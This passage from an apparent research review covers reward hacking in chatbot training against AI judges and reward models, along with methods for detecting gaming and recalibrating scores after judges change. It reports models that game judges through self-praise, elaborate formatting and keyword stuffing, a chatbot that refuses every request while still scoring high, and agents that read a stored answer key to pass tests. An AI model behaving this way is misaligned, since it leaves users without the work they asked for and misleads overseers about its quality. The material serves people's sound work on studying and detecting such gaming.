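When the small judge did reason, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, but only if the small judge had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

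| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, learned from the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

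The agreement figures, where 100 is perfect agreement, were measured on a fixed set of answers. They did not predict how well a judge would hold up in training. The judges in the third and fourth rows agreed with the reference judge almost equally well. Yet chatbots trained against one of them gamed it in a way that showed in the reference scores, while those trained against the other got high reference scores.

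Those high scores were misleading as well. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a chatbot trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every answer, the chatbot refused the user's request and added text that made the refusal look correct. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic.

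The chatbot, a small model by current standards, also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 rated its answers better than another system's about 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85%.

A company in this position would see excellent scores from its own judge, a larger reference judge and a public benchmark, although a user who asked for an essay would see at once that the chatbot had not written one. The reference judge was not used directly to train the chatbot, but it was used to train the small judge, so the two judges probably shared weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was not used to train either the small judge or the chatbot, which suggests that some weaknesses are common to many language models. The result depends on the chatbot, since the other two chatbots scored lower on the benchmark.

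### When gaming starts

In real training nobody knows exactly which features a judge overvalues, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one chosen feature. This is the formula s = q + b·g with a known b and g, except that the first judge's score stands in for quality.

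The features were particular words, a certain format, good wishes to the user, and praise for the answer within the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and health questions, with one feature at a time. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the model learned to earn the bonus while the first judge's score stalled or fell. It never learned to in the other two, perhaps because its answers rarely contained the feature to begin with.

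Tests after training showed what the gaming had cost:

| Training | Instruction-following test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The model was worse after training with the self-praise bonus than before it. But the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, up from 10.3 before training, so a company that relied on this benchmark would have missed the decline.

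Gaming began between step 68 and step 478 of training, and it began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers than when it appeared mainly in poor ones. A plausible reason is that training for quality also makes features of good answers more common, so the model soon produces the feature and receives the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, although it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

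Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the onset of gaming from training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, picks out a feature that may be spreading, and measures how common it is at different steps to narrow down when the rise began. The best version detected the gaming in all six runs, and its estimates differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs. A feature such as a cheerful closing line looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly all of them. All six runs contained gaming, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

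Gaming can also start by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, covering four models and four mixtures of tasks. In one run, the share of factual questions that a GPT-4o judge marked correct jumped after about 400 steps. In a check on 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had started to write longer answers with elaborate formatting.

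Su had the same judge grade the same answers five times to test whether its grading was erratic. The share marked correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time. In the threshold model, σ was small and the error lay in b·g. Averaging repeated ratings would not have removed that error, just as averaging many human raters doesn't remove a bias they share.

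To confirm that formatting was the cause, Su had GPT-4o reformat the original model's answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. GPT-4o might also have corrected some answers while reformatting them, so part of this increase could reflect better answers.

The other 15 runs showed nothing similar, so an exploitable judge does not always lead to gaming. Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new judge is better, because the problem appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old one.

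### Gaming without training the model

Optimizing a system against a judge can inflate its scores even if nobody changes the model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that check contracts. To improve the agents, another model rewrites their instructions, and the system keeps rewrites that raise the score. One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The rewritten instructions made the agent put those keywords into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

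In the same project, agents got a perfect score by a cruder method. Agents with access to stored files found the answer key and passed all 47 cases in a test, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1%. They were caught because they had also "solved" a case whose reference answer was mistaken, a nonsensical result that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This catches agents that copy the answers, but it would not have caught the keywords.

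### Removing one bias at a time

Once a company knows that its judge overvalues length, it can subtract points for long answers. But judges have more than one bias. With two overvalued features, the score is

s = q + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂.

A penalty that cancels the first feature leaves the second as a way to raise the score without improving the answer.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters. They trained it against a reward model four times with no length penalty, four times with a moderate one and four times with a strong one. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the chatbot express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been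 before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

A company would probably not notice this if it tested the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and a correction that lowers quality can all give identical results on such a set, even if the company knows the true quality of every answer in it. These outcomes differ only in the answers the policy writes after training against the corrected reward. The researchers therefore recommend on-policy measurements that track several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. They examined 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

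### Criteria written after reading the answer

Many judges write criteria for a good answer before they give a score. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a flaw in this process that it calls principle drift. A judge that reads the answer before writing its criteria tends to choose criteria that suit the answer.

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a lighthouse. One answer tells a complete story, and another offers a few vague sentences about the sea. A judge that reads each answer before choosing its criteria may list plot and character for the first, and mood and restraint for the second. Both answers can then get top marks against different standards. In the threshold model, the boundary depends on the answer being scored. Training then favours answers that lead the judge to set an easy standard, and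 the paper reports that models learn to write showy or evasive answers for this reason.

The remedy is to have the judge write its criteria from the question alone. *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, the project's page, describes this as the first of two stages. In the second, the judge sees the answer and scores it against those criteria. The criteria therefore carry no information about the answer beyond what the question provides. The judge can also write them once and reuse them for every answer to the same question. This saves computation and means that training compares answers scored against the same standard.

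The researchers used this judge to train an 8-billion-parameter model for creative writing. According to the paper's summary for non-specialists, training became more stable, gaming became much harder, and answers improved noticeably on creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks.

Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after the score also matters. Wahi tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to reference scores for 54 software directories. Four rounds of better instructions did not help. Having the judge give its reasons first, with the criteria unchanged, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that scores first makes up reasons afterwards to defend the score. The gain is only five directories, or three compared with the original instructions, and most of the reference scores came from another model. Giving reasons first also does nothing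 to stop principle drift, because a judge can still bend its criteria after reading an answer.

Fixed criteria prevent only one way of gaming a judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judge in the second row of the table used criteria that the reference judge had written from the question, without seeing the answer. This judge agreed with the reference judge more than it did without criteria, but the chatbots still learned to game it.

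### When both scores rise

Training a model against a judge does not always have bad results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria fixed in advance. A judge decided which criteria an answer met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

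With the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score rose closely together. With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

The researchers also looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, and counted those that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions with the weak judge, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge still made much the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. Each setting had only one training run, though the weak judge's medical result also appeared with two larger models.

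On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The decline didn't show in the weak judge's score, which was highest at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the decline without a second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap shrinks as the model learns to answer that way without seeing the criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A company could stop training when the gap stops shrinking.

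Problems remained even with the strong judge. When the panel members compared medical answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% if they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

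The criteria probably explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A model can therefore meet more criteria by adding material, and lose little if some of it is false or irrelevant. HealthBench also gives about 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain, so the strong-judge model's steady progress there is not conclusive evidence that its answers improved. A company that trains a model on a checklist should also have some answers rated by people or judges who have not seen the checklist.

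## Retraining the reward model while the policy changes

In most of the experiments on gaming, the grader stayed frozen while the chatbot changed. Developers who improve a chatbot over many months often retrain the reward model too, using people's preferences between the chatbot's latest answers. This helps it judge what the chatbot now writes. But each retraining produces a new grader, and the usual training method does nothing to keep the new scores comparable with the old ones.

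### Why reward models go out of date

Training pushes a chatbot towards answers that were rare in the comparisons its reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy at Meta, where they trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies in four batches, dated September to December 2024. After each batch, Meta trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the same reply as the annotator.

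| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the September model was of little use on a batch dated less than a month later. Each retraining raised accuracy on the newest batch above 72% and barely lowered it on the older ones. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading finished conversations, the September model got 60.8% on its own batch and at most 51.3% on later ones. The chatbot's progress may not explain the whole drop, since users' topics and the product also changed during those months.

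Collecting more comparisons of old answers would not fully solve the problem. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), what a reward model learns depends on which answers it was trained on, even with unlimited data. One reason is that it gives each answer a single score, and people's preferences don't always fit on a single scale. People might prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, a brief one to a funny one, and a funny one to a detailed one. No three scores can match all of these preferences, so the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are most common in the data. A model that compares two answers directly can represent such preferences, although with limited data it also works best on the kinds of answers it has seen.

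### The refresh cycle

Suppose the chatbot company updates its reward model regularly. The current chatbot writes two answers to each of several thousand prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. The company adds these choices to its earlier comparisons and trains a new reward model on them all. It then trains the chatbot against the new model for a while and repeats the process with answers from the improved chatbot.

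Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early version of this cycle at Anthropic, which trained new reward models and policies about once a week. A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning about 80% of the time. Calibration was worse among high-scoring answers, probably because the data contained few of them. The weekly cycle was meant to fix this, since the best available chatbot could supply more high-scoring answers.

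The researchers tested whether the fresh answers themselves helped, rather than just the additional data, by training two chatbots on equally large sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set came from their original models. The other was an even mix of comparisons from those models, from best-of-n sampling and from recently trained chatbots. People preferred the chatbot trained on the mix. However, the final reward model still agreed with people less often on comparisons between answers from the recently trained chatbots (67%) than on those between answers from the original models (74%), probably because good answers are harder to tell apart.

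Meta followed a similar routine for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators delivered comparisons every week, and Meta gathered preferences on the latest models before each new round of training, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without this new data. Meta also built its reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model that lacks information the chatbot has may reward invented facts.

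The company also has to decide how long each round of training should last, since the chatbot can game a new reward model too. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth version of their chatbot. The reward model for users' conversations gave it a win rate of 70.7%, while the one for internal test conversations gave it 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and another barely changed. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, but the trial did provide evidence from outside the reward models.

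### The arbitrary zero

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_a and r_b are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If one answer scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the formula gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of winning. If the company then retrains its reward model and every score comes out 0.8 higher, the two answers score 2.3 and 1.3. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 73%, and the predictions for all other pairs of answers are also unchanged.

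But if the company counts every answer above 2.0 as excellent, the answer that previously scored 1.5 now qualifies. If the old scores followed a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, 15.9% of answers used to qualify. With the new model 42.1% do, although neither the answers nor anyone's preferences have changed. The company would have to raise the boundary to 2.8 for the same answers to qualify as before.

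Shifts like this can easily happen because training only on differences between scores doesn't fix their overall level, which then depends on accidents such as the model's starting point. For example, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) start each new reward model with a randomly set output layer. Bai and colleagues warn that their reward models' scores are "not directly meaningful" and therefore look at differences between scores.

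The level of the scores can also shift by a different amount for each prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A new reward model could add 0.8 to the score of every programming answer and subtract 0.8 from the score of every cooking answer without changing its predictions of which answers people prefer. If the two topics are equally common, the average score stays the same, but more programming answers and fewer cooking answers pass the cut-off. Even a frozen reward model can therefore apply different standards to different topics.

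The formula does fix the unit of the scale, since doubling every reward would raise the 73% to 88%. But the unit depends on how consistently people choose. If new annotators pick the better answer only 65% of the time, the best-fitting difference shrinks from 1 to 0.62. If all differences shrink by that proportion and the mean stays at 1, only about 5% of answers pass the cut-off at 2.0, instead of 15.9%. Changes to the training method can also change the scale. *Llama 2* modifies the usual formula to push scores further apart when annotators call one answer "significantly better", so a company that adopted this halfway through would stretch its scale.

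The people who train the chatbot may not notice the shift, because many training algorithms are unaffected by a constant added to every score. But it does affect release decisions, review queues and monthly reports, where the company compares a score with a fixed number.

### Restoring the boundary

The simplest repair is to score the same reference answers with the old and new reward models, then subtract the difference in their averages from the new model's scores. If 200 reference answers average 0.6 under the old model and 1.4 under the new one, the company subtracts 0.8 from all new scores. Bai and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when they compared several reward models. The reference answers must stay the same, because resetting the average on each month's new answers would also remove any real improvement from the scores.

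This repair assumes that the reference answers should have the same average score as before, which may be wrong if the new model has corrected a mistake. Suppose the old model gave padded answers one point too many, the new one does not, and 40% of the reference answers are padded. The average falls by 0.4. Adding 0.4 to every new score restores the average but wrongly lifts an unpadded answer from 1.7 to 2.1, past the boundary. The company can check for this by comparing how much scores shifted in different groups of reference answers, such as long and short ones or those on different topics.

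A second fix sets the cut-off using human labels instead of the old scores. People mark a few hundred answers as excellent or not, and the company places the cut-off where an answer is equally likely to get either label. Labels on answers near the cut-off are the most useful, because the very best and worst answers are easy to classify.

With the same labels, the company can also turn every score s into a probability that the answer is excellent:

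p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

Platt scaling converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen to fit the labels. If the old model's scores give a = 1 and b = −2, a score of 2.0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 1.5 means 38%. For a new model whose scores are all 0.8 higher, the fit gives b = −2.8. The answer that scored 1.5 now scores 2.3 but still has a probability of 38%, and the 50% point moves from 2.0 to 2.8. A rule such as "excellent means at least 50%" therefore picks out the same answers after retraining. If retraining stretches the scale, a adjusts to compensate.

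Bai and colleagues studied calibration on comparisons between two answers. A reward model can predict perfectly which answer people will prefer and still have an arbitrary zero. Fitting probabilities to labels sets this zero, but the labellers' own standard can change. Using the same labelled answers for the old and new models prevents such a change from creating a difference between them. A single a and b can't correct shifts that differ by topic, so the company may need separate fits for its main topics.

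### What helped over four rounds

Retraining should also make the reward model harder to game. Wolf and colleagues tested this in a simulation of four rounds. A large reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, as in the earlier work on overoptimisation. In each round the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large model compared the answers, and a small reward model learned from the comparisons. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the small reward models had 70 million. The researchers ran nearly every set-up eight times with different random seeds.

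After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its original version exceeded about 200. When the policy restarted from its original version in each round, the true reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at that distance. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training it on only the latest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, worked less well. The advantage of using all the comparisons therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of data, which by the fourth round was four times as large. Fresh answers also helped, since a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the one from the first round.

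Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling all the data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or parameters was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data.

The largest risk was in how each round began. Restarting the policy from its original version was the most reliable choice. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it kept the bad habits it had learned by gaming earlier reward models, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A compromise was to start from

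new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained policy,

where the formula applies to the models' parameters and η lies between 0 and 1. This improved steadily but did not catch up with a full restart, and it could not rescue the runs with the worst gaming. A company that finds its reward model has been rewarding padding should therefore not assume that a better reward model will train the padding away.

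Most methods improved little after the third round, and some gaming remained under every method after the fourth. The models were very small, and the simulated rater never changed its standard, whereas people may change theirs over several months. The study doesn't test whether a cut-off would have kept its meaning. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the scores from the reward models and the simulated rater to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing their distributions, which removes the kind of shift that moves a boundary.

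Developers can search for a reward model's weaknesses before ordinary training exposes them. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to manage reinforcement learning, describes a method called ARES that finds cases in which the policy and the reward model both fail. ARES retrains the reward model on those cases and then trains the policy against the repaired version.

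### Old judges and newer answers

Language models fine-tuned as judges become outdated in the same way. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult maths problems of which older, weaker models had solved 17–26% and newer, stronger ones 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The researchers trained three base models as judges using three methods, once on the older models' answers and once on the newer models' answers.

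All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones, so familiarity matters, even if newer answers are also harder to judge. In the most direct comparison, where both groups judged the same newer answers, the judges trained on newer answers beat their counterparts in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

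Companies may also need a refreshed judge to re-rate old answers, for example to compare this year's chatbot with last year's. On old answers, the judges trained on newer answers did almost as well as those trained on older ones, with differences between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that a refreshed judge can replace an old one with little loss. This holds for choosing the better of two answers, but the experiment used no cut-offs, so a refreshed judge that gives ratings could match the old one's accuracy and still be much more lenient.

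A company may be able to give an old judge further training rather than train a new one from scratch. With one of the training methods, new judges beat the three old ones by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points on newer answers. When the researchers trained the old judges further on newer answers, those leads shrank to 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points.

Nearly all judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training. The company should therefore refresh its prompts as well as its answers, especially if its users have begun to ask for different things.

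### A frozen reward that stayed calibrated

A reward does not always go out of date when the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, using a frozen judge with about 27 billion parameters. The judge gave the probability that the final answer was correct, without access to the answer key. To calibrate the judge, they averaged its verdicts over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models.

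With the answer key, the reward could be compared with the truth on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A judge built on the same base model, but with its probabilities read in the ordinary way, stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. The policy improved without score inflation, and nobody had to retrain the judge.

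The same calibration failed on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly got wrong, the judge's average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A plausible explanation is that correct answers were more common in the calibration data, at 36%. If the judge separated right from wrong answers equally well in both sets, an answer it rated at 50% would have only about a 27% chance of being correct on the hard problems. In the main experiment, correct answers were more common than in the calibration data, which fits the slight underestimate there. A frozen calibration may therefore understate a policy's progress as correct answers become more common.

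Calibration on maths also carried over poorly to programming, where only 74% of the answers the judge had rated above 0.9 before calibration were correct. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A small set of new labels can correct much of the error without retraining, if the company knows where to collect them.

The main result comes from one training run with a judge much larger than the policy, and both researchers work for the company that built the judge. A hundred steps is also short, because gaming began only after several hundred steps in some earlier experiments, although steps are not equivalent across experiments.

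The answer key limits the result even more. On these problems "correct" has a fixed meaning, so the researchers could get reliable labels for the calibration and check the reward against the truth throughout training. The chatbot company has no answer key for "excellent", so its labels would have to come from people. If their standard shifted, the boundary could shift with it even while the reward stayed perfectly calibrated to their labels.

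## Replacing the judge with a newer version

A company that uses a prompted language model as its judge can replace it without training anything. When a new model comes out, someone changes the model's name in the settings and leaves the prompt and cut-offs as they are, and the ratings then come from a different grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a common assumption that newer judges are harsher. If that were reliably true, a company could expect its scores to fall after the change.

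### Three things that can change

Zhang and Yang write the score that version v of a judge gives to an item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v·z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The judge multiplies each assessment by its weight in w_v, adds up the results, and adds an offset b_v that is the same for every item. The function g_v then turns the total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

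Suppose a judge scores research proposals out of 10 for soundness and for novelty, then averages the two to get an overall score. Proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty. Both get an overall score of 6.

If the new version has an offset of 1, both proposals score 7. This kind of offset, which can appear when a company retrains a reward model, shifts the origin of the scale without changing the order of the items. Raising every cut-off by 1 restores the old standard.

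If the new version instead weights soundness at 0.75 and novelty at 0.25, A scores 7 and B scores 5, so the order of the items has changed. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because it would have to turn the same 6 into both a 7 and a 5.

The third possibility is that g_v becomes almost flat, so that nearly every proposal gets a 7. The judge may still detect differences between the proposals, but its scores no longer show them.

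An upgrade can change all three at once. An evaluator can infer from the scores which kind of change dominates, but not the weights, because nobody observes z(x).

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of neighbouring open-weight models. Both versions in each pair scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. Open weights let them keep exact copies of each judge. They preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and planned analyses for each stage before they saw any of its results.

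The 348 proposals came from machine-learning conference submissions, and human reviewers had already assessed their soundness. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 as anchors: 12 clean ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The table's wider pool contains 220 other proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and "separation" is the gap between clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

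| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

The Qwen result clearly contradicts the assumption that newer judges are harsher. A shift of 0.3 would also matter to the chatbot company, because it would raise the share of 5s from 15.9% to 24.2%, just as lowering the top boundary from 1 to 0.7 would.

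The direction of Gemma's shift is uncertain. The shift on the wider pool could be due to chance, and the shift on the anchors is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the average hardly matters. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, while changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference.

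Because so many scores are tied, Mistral's top 30% depends largely on how the company breaks ties, and a random selection would replace 70% of the old one. Rescoring with the same judge also changes the selection. When each judge scored the pool a second time, between 24% and 29% of the top group changed for the two Qwen versions. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrade added about 12 percentage points to this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. That comparison implies a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, which is quite different from the table, so the exact percentages are unreliable. All three upgrades nevertheless changed the selection more than rescoring with the same judge did.

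A newer model might score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, and lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Basic facts therefore don't explain the difference, but expert knowledge might, because the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found.

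### Why one formula can't correct every score

The obvious repair is to have both judges score some items and fit a formula such as

new score = γ × old score + δ.

The company could then convert its old scores to the new scale. Zhang and Yang fitted γ and δ on 24 anchors and required the formula to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The formula failed this requirement for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. The old Gemma had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate γ, and the formula made the gap far larger.

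Better data helped reduce the average gap. When fitted on 80 proposals from the wider pool, the formula typically removed 81% of the gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. Even when fitted on the whole pool, it removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved.

With Gemma, for example, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. These changes largely cancel out in the average, and adding the same number to every score can't reproduce them. Stretching the scale could, but only if the old version had already given weak proposals lower scores than strong ones. If it gave a weak and a strong proposal both a 7, they would still have the same score after stretching.

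The new judge may also find different faults. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. In 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, the two versions made essentially the same assessment but gave it a different score. No human checked these classifications, but they suggest that changes in the scale explain only part of the change in scores.

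Noise also explains some of the remaining variation. When Zhang and Yang repeated the scoring, the differences between versions on individual proposals were fairly consistent for Gemma (a correlation of 0.81 between the two rounds) but not for Qwen (0.25). Much of Qwen's remaining variation would therefore have appeared without any upgrade, and the formula could not have been expected to predict it.

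A new judge can change the ranking of proposals without making it worse. Of the six judges, the new Gemma agreed best with the human reviewers about which proposals were sound, with a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A company might reasonably want this judge but still be unable to compare its scores with the old ones.

### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before it scores anything important. The test asks three questions in order.

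| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half of the scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Have ranks moved? | The two judges' rankings agree less with each other than either judge's repeated rankings do | Rescore the items, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of items change sides at the cut-off | Calibrate on the anchors |

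The order matters because a later remedy can hide an earlier problem. If a company calibrated against the collapsed Mistral judge, the resulting formula would convert almost every old score into the same number, even though the average would match perfectly.

A collapse requires both triggers. Mistral's separation of 0.24 is close to the limit of 0.30, and when Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, it fell below the limit only about half the time. The share of identical scores was far from its limit.

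Kendall's τ can answer the second question. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the wider pool, τ was 0.61 between the two Qwen versions, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 between repeated rankings by the same version. The rankings therefore changed more than noise would explain, although Zhang and Yang describe Qwen's change as mainly a change of origin.

They estimate that the test takes about 200 calls to the judges. Around 24 anchors are enough for judges that work normally, as long as the set includes both clean and flawed items. The company would have to choose the anchors deliberately, because a small random sample may contain too few of one kind to calculate the separation.

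They then tried the test on two pairs of commercial models that had not been used to set the thresholds. In each trial, each judge scored all 48 anchors three times, for a total of 288 calls. A score of 6 was the cut-off for acceptance.

| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average anchor score | 5.96 → 5.25 | 4.75 → 5.48 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
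| Separation | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Anchors that changed sides | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Verdict | Calibrate | Calibrate |

For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang checked the test's result on 220 further proposals. The new version was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the accept-or-reject decision changed for 33% of the proposals. This confirmed that calibration was needed, but the problem was larger than the anchors had indicated. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. It could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because this kind of calibration does not alter their ranking. Zhang and Yang did no such follow-up for the DeepSeek pair, in which V4 Pro is a more capable model from the same series as Flash, not its successor.

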